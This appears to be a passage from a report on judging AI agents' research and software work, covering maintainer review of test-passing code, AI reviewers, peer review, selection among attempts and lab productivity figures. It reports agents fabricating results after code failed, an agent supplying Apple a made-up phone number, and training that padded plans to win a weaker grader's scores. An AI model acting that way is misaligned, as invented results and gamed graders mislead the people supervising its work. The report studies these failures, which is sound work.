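Software offers the best evidence on automatic scoring, because many projects have both tests and people who decide what to accept. METR's *Research Update* describes an early comparison from 2025, in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Of its attempts, 38% passed tests written by the original developers. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have used unchanged. The four of these that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't work properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do a whole task.

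METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 code changes by five models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

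Maintainers rejected some of the code for its style, but rejected other code because it didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, had only one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit. Models also seemed to improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but that difference is not statistically significant when METR includes only the best models of their time.

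Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample. Of the 27 problems checked, only one had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers approved.

### Proofs and understanding

A proof checker can remove nearly all doubt about whether a proof is correct, but mathematicians still disagree about how much a correct proof is worth. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration opposing AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*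 that the declaration came three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

*25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports the medallists' argument that famous problems were useful milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the method until a student could follow it. If companies skip this work, the number of solved problems no longer indicates how much people have learned. The medallists also object that companies rush out solutions without citing the earlier work behind them. They do not call for a halt, and they accept that AI could speed up real understanding.

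Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but declined to sign it. Some mathematicians want understanding mainly to solve problems, while others solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and Gowers did not want to call either attitude wrong (*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, 2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind raises a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), arguing that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before, for example when computers began to assist with proofs, and that people can study an AI's proof after it appears.

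No scoring method can fully settle this dispute, because it is partly about what mathematics is for. A supervisor can still ask whether anyone understands a verified proof well enough to use its method elsewhere. If nobody does, the project has produced a true statement but may not yet have advanced the field much.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads finished work and returns a verdict or a set of marks. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested one that uses a rubric. The benchmark has 201 research topics taken from workshops at leading AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet separately mark an agent's ideas, experiments and papers on criteria such as novelty and soundness, and the benchmark averages their marks. Ten experienced human reviewers also marked some of the agents' work. A model's marks matched a person's about as closely as two people's marks matched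 each other.

This is a low standard if people hardly agree, as in TASTE, where researchers' first preferences matched only slightly more often than chance. The marks were also high and close together, with six models averaging between 7.7 and 8.1 out of 10 overall for their research ideas, although one was far smaller than the others. When an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked them much higher than Gemini did. It may have favoured its own work, or it may give higher marks in general.

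More direct evidence points to a bias towards approval. The models in SoundnessBench approved most of the unsound proposals, and one outside tool in the shadow evaluations recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected. Other AI reviewers may be too strict, like the subagent that never accepted a draft. A supervisor can test a reviewer by giving it several papers already known to be good or bad and counting how many of each it accepts.

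A lenient reviewer's rejections are more informative than its approvals. At the approval rates in SoundnessBench, an approval raises the probability that a proposal is sound from 58% to only 63%, while a rejection lowers it to 30%. The figures may differ for finished papers, but a supervisor should generally give little weight to an AI reviewer's approval and read its objections carefully.

Letting the reviewer see the underlying files should also help, as it did for the judge in Fei and colleagues' study of 800 research runs. A reviewer that sees only the PDF can't discover that an experiment never ran.

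### Blind peer review

The first AI-written paper to pass peer review came from a system built by the company Sakana AI and university researchers, described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025). After choosing an idea, the system builds a simple prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries several versions of the code in parallel, and a language model picks the best one to develop further. It repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds before writing the paper.

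Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions, and would have been accepted if the team hadn't withdrawn it, as agreed in advance. The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a model combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it generally doesn't. The reviewers appreciated the negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should have worked. The team also examined the paper themselves and found further problems, including inaccurate captions and a possible overlap between datasets.

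Workshops have lower standards for acceptance than main conferences. With only one success in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. In 2025, Zochi, a system from the company Intology, produced a paper that appeared in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. However, people helped to prepare that manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers.

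Peer review is also an unreliable measure for human papers. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the papers accepted in the first. These two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and they disagree on 25, then about 12 or 13 papers are accepted only by the first committee, which is half of its acceptances. Two committees that each picked 25 papers at random would disagree on about 37, so the real committees did better than chance, but not by much.

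This randomness makes it easy to get a bad paper accepted by submitting many. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The developer can expect about two acceptances and 18 rejections, and can announce the acceptances without mentioning the rejections. Even with a 2% chance per paper, 100 submissions would give an 87% chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is now cheap enough to make submitting in bulk practical. The same problem arises when an agent keeps resubmitting a draft to an AI reviewer until it gets a favourable verdict.

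### Expert grading and open-world evaluation

Experts who have worked on a question for months can check much more than an ordinary reviewer. NeurIPS does not expect reviewers to verify every line of a paper, and it often has to assign them papers outside their speciality. The graders in the shadow evaluations knew the problems well enough to identify the published methods that an agent had partly duplicated. But they also had their own answers in mind, and grading took so long that the study could cover only two papers.

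Shadow evaluations are a type of open-world evaluation. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* defines these by five loose criteria: the agent works in a real setting, the task would take a person days or weeks, there are only a few tasks, people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and the evaluators judge the result mainly by studying the agent's logs. An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five.

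The project in which an agent published an iPhone app shows why the logs matter. The app passed Apple's review, which was the test of success. But the agent had given Apple a made-up phone number instead of asking the team for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. The app's sound switch also didn't work. Apple's approval therefore showed that the agent could complete the process, but not that it had done so honestly or well.

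Evaluators also have to decide in advance what they are measuring. Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into software a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users reported that it failed on the simplest standard example until they changed its setup. The project was impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but weaker evidence that they can make a finished product.

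Open-world evaluations can't reliably rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The internet changes between runs, and human help makes it harder to tell what the agent could have done alone. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so even careful evaluators will miss things. The paper recommends doing trial runs to find faults in the set-up, recording every human intervention, and publishing the logs so that others can look for what the evaluators missed.

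### Results that do not match the code

Graders who read only the paper also have to trust that the agent did what the paper describes. In MLR-Bench, coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. Chen and colleagues repeatedly found that the code had failed to run and the agent had made up results so that it could continue. They also found that models were good at writing well-structured papers, so these problems were hard to detect from the writing.

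Those agents ran on models from early 2025, and later checks had mixed results. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting by the main agents in the shadow evaluations, but most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* failed an integrity check. The studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or distorted experiments that strengthened a paper's conclusions, while *Into the Unknown* failed a paper for a single false description. Results on that integrity check also varied widely between models. Newer agents may be more honest on average, but a supervisor still has to check each project.

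### How to judge a finished project

Suppose an agent delivers a paper reporting that a small language model learns more from a little clean text than from a lot of messy text. A supervisor could judge it as follows.

1. Open the results files first. Take the main number from the abstract and find the file and log that produced it. Look for crashes and missing runs around that point, because agents have made up results after their code failed. If no file contains the number, send the work back before reading further.
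2. Compare the code with the description of the method. Check that the script really filtered the text, that both models had the same amount of training, and that none of the test text was in the training data. Also check whether the agent found an answer online. METR had to exclude several runs from its 2025 study because the agent had found the original developers' solution.
3. Check other numbers at random. If a tenth of the numbers in the paper don't match the files, five random checks have a 41% chance of finding at least one mismatch, and 20 checks have an 88% chance.
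4. Rerun the main comparison on a clean machine. Ask the agent for one script that reproduces every result, as the agents in the shadow evaluations provided. Since the script will also reproduce the agent's mistakes, run it again with new seeds and on text that the agent never used. Add a trivial baseline, such as a random selection of text. If a full rerun costs too much, repeat the smallest experiment that could overturn the conclusion.
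5. Test the broadest claims. "Clean text is better" covers far more than one model and one filter, so try a second filter or a different size of model. If the paper concludes that something can't work, run the same test on a case where the effect is known to exist. Search for the closest earlier work, too. An AI reviewer can list possible objections, but someone who knows the subject should decide which of them are fatal.
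6. Ask how many attempts there were. Find out how many projects the agent started, how many papers anyone submitted, and who chose this one. Then count the comparisons in the logs. If a result had a 1% chance of arising by luck and the agent made 20 independent comparisons, there was an 18% chance that at least one would look that good. Ask what people contributed as well. If nobody can answer these questions, treat the result as an idea to test again from the beginning.

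## Why agents do worse without a checkable answer

An expert can spend days judging a finished project and still get it wrong. An agent has to make similar judgements throughout a project when deciding which of its ideas and results to keep. Bad choices could explain why agents do worse on open-ended research, but there are at least four other explanations, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
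|---|---|
| Selection: agents can't tell their good attempts from their bad ones | Experts would find good work among the attempts an agent discarded |
| Training: developers can reward correct answers but rarely good judgement | Judgement improves once something rewards it |
| Missing records: papers leave out abandoned work | Agents start projects well but handle setbacks badly |
| Scaffold: the software around the model doesn't suit the work | The same model succeeds with different software |
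| Confounding: open-ended projects are also longer and face stricter graders | The gap shrinks when length and grading are the same |

### Choosing between attempts

If each attempt at a problem independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. A perfect verifier will find any success, so the agent solves the problem about 98% of the time.

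On average, 4 of the 200 attempts are good and 196 are bad. If a judge who approves 80% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones replaces the verifier, the judge will approve an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 good attempts and 0.2 × 196 = 39.2 bad ones. Only 3.2 of the 42.4 approved attempts, or about 7.5%, are good. An agent that submits one of the approved attempts at random will usually fail, even though it has almost certainly produced at least one good attempt.

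Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is good, and let t and f be the judge's approval rates for good and bad attempts. An agent that makes N attempts and submits a random approved one succeeds with probability

(tp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = tp + f(1 − p).

With the figures above, this is 1.6% for one attempt, 6.9% for ten and 7.5% for 200, so the last 190 attempts add less than one percentage point. A judge who approved every good attempt would raise this 7.5% limit only to 9.3%, while cutting the approval of bad attempts from 20% to 2% would raise it to 45%.

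A 2% success rate is realistic for hard problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI, and then human experts, screened 700 open conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They found solutions to 13, eight of which were already in the literature.

The gap between producing a good answer and choosing it can be large. A small Llama model eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of competition mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. The 98% in the worked example is optimistic, because real attempts tend to fail on the same problems. The Llama model solved an average problem 27% of the time, which would give 96% success within ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, according to Iyengar, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

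More judges would help if their mistakes were independent. If three such judges all had to approve an attempt, 57% of the approved attempts would be good. But in one of Iyengar's tests, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If the judges' mistakes were independent, only 14% of wrong answers would fool that many, even if each judge had a 50% chance of being fooled. A majority vote can make the approved work worse if it increases false approvals by a larger factor than true ones. This happened with AI judges on mathematics problems but not on graduate-level science questions.

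False approvals also become more common as a search continues. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this using software tests to check answers. Agents solve the easy problems within a few attempts, and wrong answers to the hard ones that remain are more likely to pass. If wrong answers are harmful, the damage from further attempts can outweigh the benefit. *NOVA* (2026) adds that once an agent accepts a false result, the error can spread to later attempts.

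Selection can't fully explain the failures in the shadow evaluations, though, because each agent worked on one project, not 200. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as a reward in training. But their reviewing subagent never approved a draft, so it may reject everything. A better test would be to run an agent many times on one question and ask experts to look for good work among the projects it dropped.

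### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and correct answers are much easier to reward than good judgement. In the talk covered by Air Street Press, Raileanu cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which won a game in 2016 partly through a move that no human would have played. The program could discover such moves because the rules of Go define winning. Research has no such rule, and an idea's value may become clear only much later. The vacuum tube eventually made electronic computers possible, but engineers invented it to amplify radio signals, so a reward for progress towards a computer would not have rewarded its invention.

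The shortage of rewards would matter less if skill learned from checkable answers carried over to other work. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on small models in *Where and What to Reward?*. They changed only the type of prompt and the reward, keeping the training method and the number of prompts the same. In some runs a rule checked each answer, and in others a reward model trained on human preferences scored the whole response. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model, as percentages.

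| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on checkable answers improved conversation considerably, but the gain soon levelled off. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3 in conversation. Training on chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. A model trained on mathematics first and chat second reached 83.2 in mathematics and 48.8 in conversation. So the model could learn both skills, but it needed a suitable reward and open-ended prompts to get much better at conversation.

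This is only indirect evidence about research, because the models were small and wrote single replies. The judge of the conversations was another model, which may have shared some preferences with the reward model. A second judge gave lower scores but ranked the models it compared in the same order.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked models to judge from a short description of a study which of four tiers of journal had published it. GPT-5.5 was right 32.3% of the time without extended reasoning and 31.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Checkable rewards have greatly improved models' reasoning, but that reasoning didn't help here. It does help with some other judgements, such as choosing experiments in TasteVal.

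### What papers leave out

Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that papers contain finished proofs, but not the failed attempts or the intuition that led to them. Most experimental papers also leave out the failed attempts and intuition behind their results. A model trained on millions of them has learned from many hypotheses that worked, but from few accounts of a researcher deciding to give up on one.

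The shadow evaluations fit this explanation. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the experts' early ideas, and the agents went wrong when those hypotheses failed. But poor selection or a lack of suitable rewards would produce the same pattern. Human students also mostly read finished papers, although they can watch a supervisor abandon a project.

Developers could test this explanation by training one copy of a model on records of abandoned projects and comparing it with another copy. They have plenty of material, since agents log their failures in detail. The lessons would probably have to come through training, because when Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of a failed run to continue from, the agents did worse on tasks that required hypotheses.

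### The scaffold

Some of the best evidence that scaffolds matter comes from mathematics. Liu describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes a proof in ordinary language and another checks it. The writer keeps its notes on failed approaches between rounds. The checker starts fresh on each draft and sees only the proof and its references, so the writer's reasoning can't influence it. A proof passes only if the checker finds no errors or gaps.

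On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 in the Rethlas system found a correct one in 44 minutes. Pharos, a later system, organises agents like a research group. With it, GPT-6 Astra found a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in geometry, in 20 hours without human help. Without Pharos, the model had failed even with an expert's guidance. Liu helped build these systems and chose the examples, so the examples show that a scaffold can make the difference between failure and success, but not how often it does.

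The agents in the shadow evaluations also had a reviewer that started afresh and saw only the paper, and the failures recurred in a second scaffold. Review may have helped less there because the criticism was harder to act on. A checker that finds an error in a proof can usually point to the faulty step, and the writer knows that the repaired step must follow from the ones before it. A scaffold can deliver a reviewer's objection that an agent picked five personality traits by hand, but the agent still needs some idea of what a better study would look like, including which traits to study instead.

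### Length and strict grading

Differences in task length and grading exaggerate the gap between how well agents do on scored and open-ended work. Agents in ResearchGym did not reach most of their main targets within 12 hours, even though they could check their score at any time. The effect of grading is clearest in METR's study of software, where maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The code was the same, so the stricter standard accounts for the whole difference. Scored tasks also usually give credit for partial progress, while a conference either accepts a paper or rejects it. Leading conferences reject most papers by human researchers too.

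The fairest comparison comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who hid the score but kept the underlying tasks the same. The models' performance appeared to drop much less than the gap between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations would suggest.

Length and grading explain only part of why agents do worse. Both agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious ideas early in a six-day project, before anyone had graded their work. A more lenient reviewer might have accepted the papers, but the agents would still have drawn broad conclusions from a few weak tests.

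### Whether agents lack creativity

Kirgis and colleagues describe a lack of creative problem solving as one of the main failures. They link it to a known weakness of language models, which often don't question the premise of a request. In August 2026, models still missed trick questions on the SimpleBench test, although they could solve much harder technical problems.

Recent mathematics makes it hard to claim that AI in general lacks creativity. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The model used a construction from number theory, and according to Liu, many mathematicians considered the method new enough for a top journal. In November, L. Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean and said that the method extends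 to a more general version of the hypothesis.

A verifier doesn't guarantee new ideas, though. Agents invented no fundamentally new methods in the speedrun or in TasteVal, where they could raise their scores by tuning and combining known ones. An agent gets no credit from a proof checker for getting closer to a proof, so it may have to find a new idea when known ones fail. This might explain the difference, but mathematics differs from machine learning in many other ways.

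In these mathematical successes, people had also already chosen the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tested AI on 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each, distinguishes solving problems from finding good ones. It found that AI could solve some problems of real interest without help, but did not test whether AI could find such problems. It also cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemmas than to prove them.

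In the shadow evaluations, the problem seems narrower. The agents had ideas but responded badly to setbacks. Better judgement about why an experiment failed might have been enough to keep them looking.

### Learning from journals and citations

If a lack of judgement is the problem, developers could try to teach models judgement from decisions that people have already made. Gong and colleagues did this with journals in eight social sciences. From each paper they extracted a short pitch containing only the research question and the theory behind it. They then trained small models on thousands of pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the paper. They tested the models on newer papers that were not used in training. In management research, they also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members.

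| Judge | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The experts' majority vote excludes the 31 of 120 pitches on which they tied. In other fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The models were also more accurate when they were more confident, averaging 94.6% on the tenth of predictions with the highest confidence.

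The comparison with experts favours the models, which were trained on 4,479 labelled examples of this task. A journal's tier is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality, since journals may favour safe or fashionable work. Some of the models may have learned style as well as substance. When the researchers shortened the pitches and removed much of the framing, the smallest GPT model's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, though a larger one's fell only from 55% to 49.2%.

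An agent rewarded by such a judge could learn to imitate the style of prestigious journals without having better ideas. Gong and colleagues did not train an agent this way. They recommend that the models sort submissions and people review the uncertain cases.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to provide the reward for training. They first trained judges to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. The best judge was right 82.7% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. They then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model wrote several ideas at a time, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

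A panel of three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge used in training was an ordinary model, not trained on citations, the figure was 73%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training the judge on citations. The ideas may have become better, or the model may have learned to write proposals that AI judges prefer. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, and in the study by Si and colleagues, AI-written ideas lost their advantage once people carried them out.

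### Rewards from written rubrics

A rubric makes the judge's task easier by dividing it into specific questions. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model to write research plans.

1. A language model reads a published paper and extracts its research goal. It also lists requirements that a good plan should meet, and another model selects the best ten.
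2. The model in training sees the goal but not the requirements, and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
3. A frozen copy of the same model sees the requirements and marks the plan. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also satisfies seven general guidelines, such as justifying its choices and avoiding unnecessary cost.
4. The reward is the share of requirements met, with a penalty if the plan is too long.

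Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the plans a model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But they thought the trained model's plan was more feasible in only 36% of comparisons.

After about 120 training steps, scores from the frozen copy used as the grader kept rising, but scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer rose with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect raised the weaker grader's scores without making the plans better. They used the version of the model from step 100.

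Developers can use the same safeguard by keeping a stronger grader out of training and stopping the training when that grader disagrees with the one used in training. For the most capable models there is no stronger grader, so people would have to do this grading. Developers can also update the training grader as the agent improves, though this has its own risks.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) tries to avoid a grader by turning open-ended tasks into a game. One player is secretly a "spy", and the players try to identify the spy from the responses. A program can check their guesses because the game assigned the role. This makes the reward objective, but a player also gets a higher reward by attracting less suspicion, which isn't necessarily the same as writing well.

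### Critic agents

Critics can supply judgement during a project without further training. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent looks for errors in a proof and another checks whether each reported error is real. It found a mistake in a number theory manuscript after Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex had found nothing in 12 rounds of review. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Liu lists.

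Critic agents are less reliable when a project involves more than proofs. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes using one agent to criticize another's work in economic theory. The critic raised false alarms about notation and demanded unnecessary generality, so a person had to sort its objections. The errors it missed were more dangerous. If both agents treat the same faulty lemma as true, neither will flag it, and a simulation run with only one random seed can appear to confirm a false claim.

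An agent that revises until a critic approves can also get approval without fixing the work, because a flawed version can pass after enough attempts. A supervisor should therefore have the final version checked by someone or something that took no part in the revisions. Another AI model is only a partial safeguard, because models often miss the same errors. For the most important claims, running a new experiment or asking an expert is safer.

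## What AI laboratories report from their own research

Researchers at AI companies give agents real work every day, usually with an expert nearby to check the result or step in. Records of this work have an advantage over benchmarks because somebody needed each task done. However, the companies decide what to count and publish, and they sell the agents they are measuring.

OpenAI described its researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Anthropic gave its own figures in *When AI builds itself* in June. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Codreanu and colleagues (2026) looked outside the companies' research teams, surveying 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI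 in Science*.

| Source | What it counts | Who counted | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks that agents complete | OpenAI, using an AI classifier in September | Mostly tasks with a recognisable outcome |
| Anthropic | Code, successful sessions and good next steps | Anthropic, with Claude judging the sessions and next steps | Both kinds, though "open-ended" mostly means troubleshooting |
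| METR | Growth in an index of benchmark scores | METR, using Anthropic's data | Well specified |
| Codreanu and colleagues | Hours saved and ideas waiting for a test | The scientists themselves | Everyday research of all kinds |

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In October, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October.

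Such a change could have a large effect. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months. If easy tasks made up 26% of the total in March and 72% in October, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, because OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks.

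According to the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the open-ended work. If a researcher asks an agent which of two ideas is worth a month of effort, for example, nobody may know the right answer until long afterwards. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, but any method that needs a known outcome will also leave out such tasks.

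Human help also greatly affects these figures. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures count only unaided successes, so they are a better guide to what an agent can do alone.

### Whether the spread follows verifiability

Success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

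If verifiability explained this spread, the code should have been the easier task, because a program can check whether new serving code gives the same outputs as the old code, and can time both. Agents do very well on a similar task when someone has built the checks in advance. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass fixed correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison between models is fair because they all start from the same code.

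The difference may be that serving code has to fit into a large existing system. It can fail in ways that no test covers, and the person who asked for it may reject it for reasons nobody wrote down. In METR's study of open-source software, passing the tests was also often not enough. An agent can therefore lack an adequate way to check its work even on a task that is verifiable in principle.

The 79% for monitoring is hard to interpret without knowing how often training runs go wrong. If three-quarters of the checks are on healthy runs, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 75% of the time. Monitoring is also repetitive and doesn't require the agent to build anything.

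Two types of task are too few to settle the matter. OpenAI could test the idea by comparing tasks of the same estimated length that did and didn't come with a working test.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence by itself about who chooses research directions, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also stated directly that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the company still described humans as "central to AI development".

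### What Anthropic counts as open-ended

Anthropic's figures seem to show much more success on open-ended work. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic defines these tasks as problems without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like.

In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days. Although the cause was unknown at first, success was easy to recognise because the jobs would stop crashing. The TabPFN agent in the shadow evaluations had no comparable way to check whether its work was good enough. Another copy of Claude judged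 whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic notes that changes in workload can shift the success rates in the short term.

A second test comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

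The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were of each kind, the judge would prefer the model's suggestion about 42% of the time at these rates. A model could still be a useful adviser if the researcher can recognise its good suggestions, but letting it make every decision would replace many good steps with worse ones.

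Anthropic also reports results from its weak-to-strong project, which scored each method by how much of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the score overstated how useful the methods would be in practice.

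### Eight times as much code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. How much it might overstate the gain can be estimated with a simple model.

In a personal analysis that some colleagues disagree with, Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case where every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, so the other work is a strict bottleneck. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time and became instantaneous, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, and so write only twice as much code. If coding used to take a share *c* of the time, the limit is 1/(1 − *c*) times as much code. An eightfold increase in code would require coding to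 have taken at least 87.5% of the time, which seems too high for most research.

More likely, engineers now write more code for each project or take on projects that were not worth the effort before. In April, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because it would probably never have spent that long on them.

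Staff surveys have a different weakness, which is that respondents may answer inaccurately. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its use of another staff survey. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

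### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided some of these problems by measuring the models instead of the staff. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

The central measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

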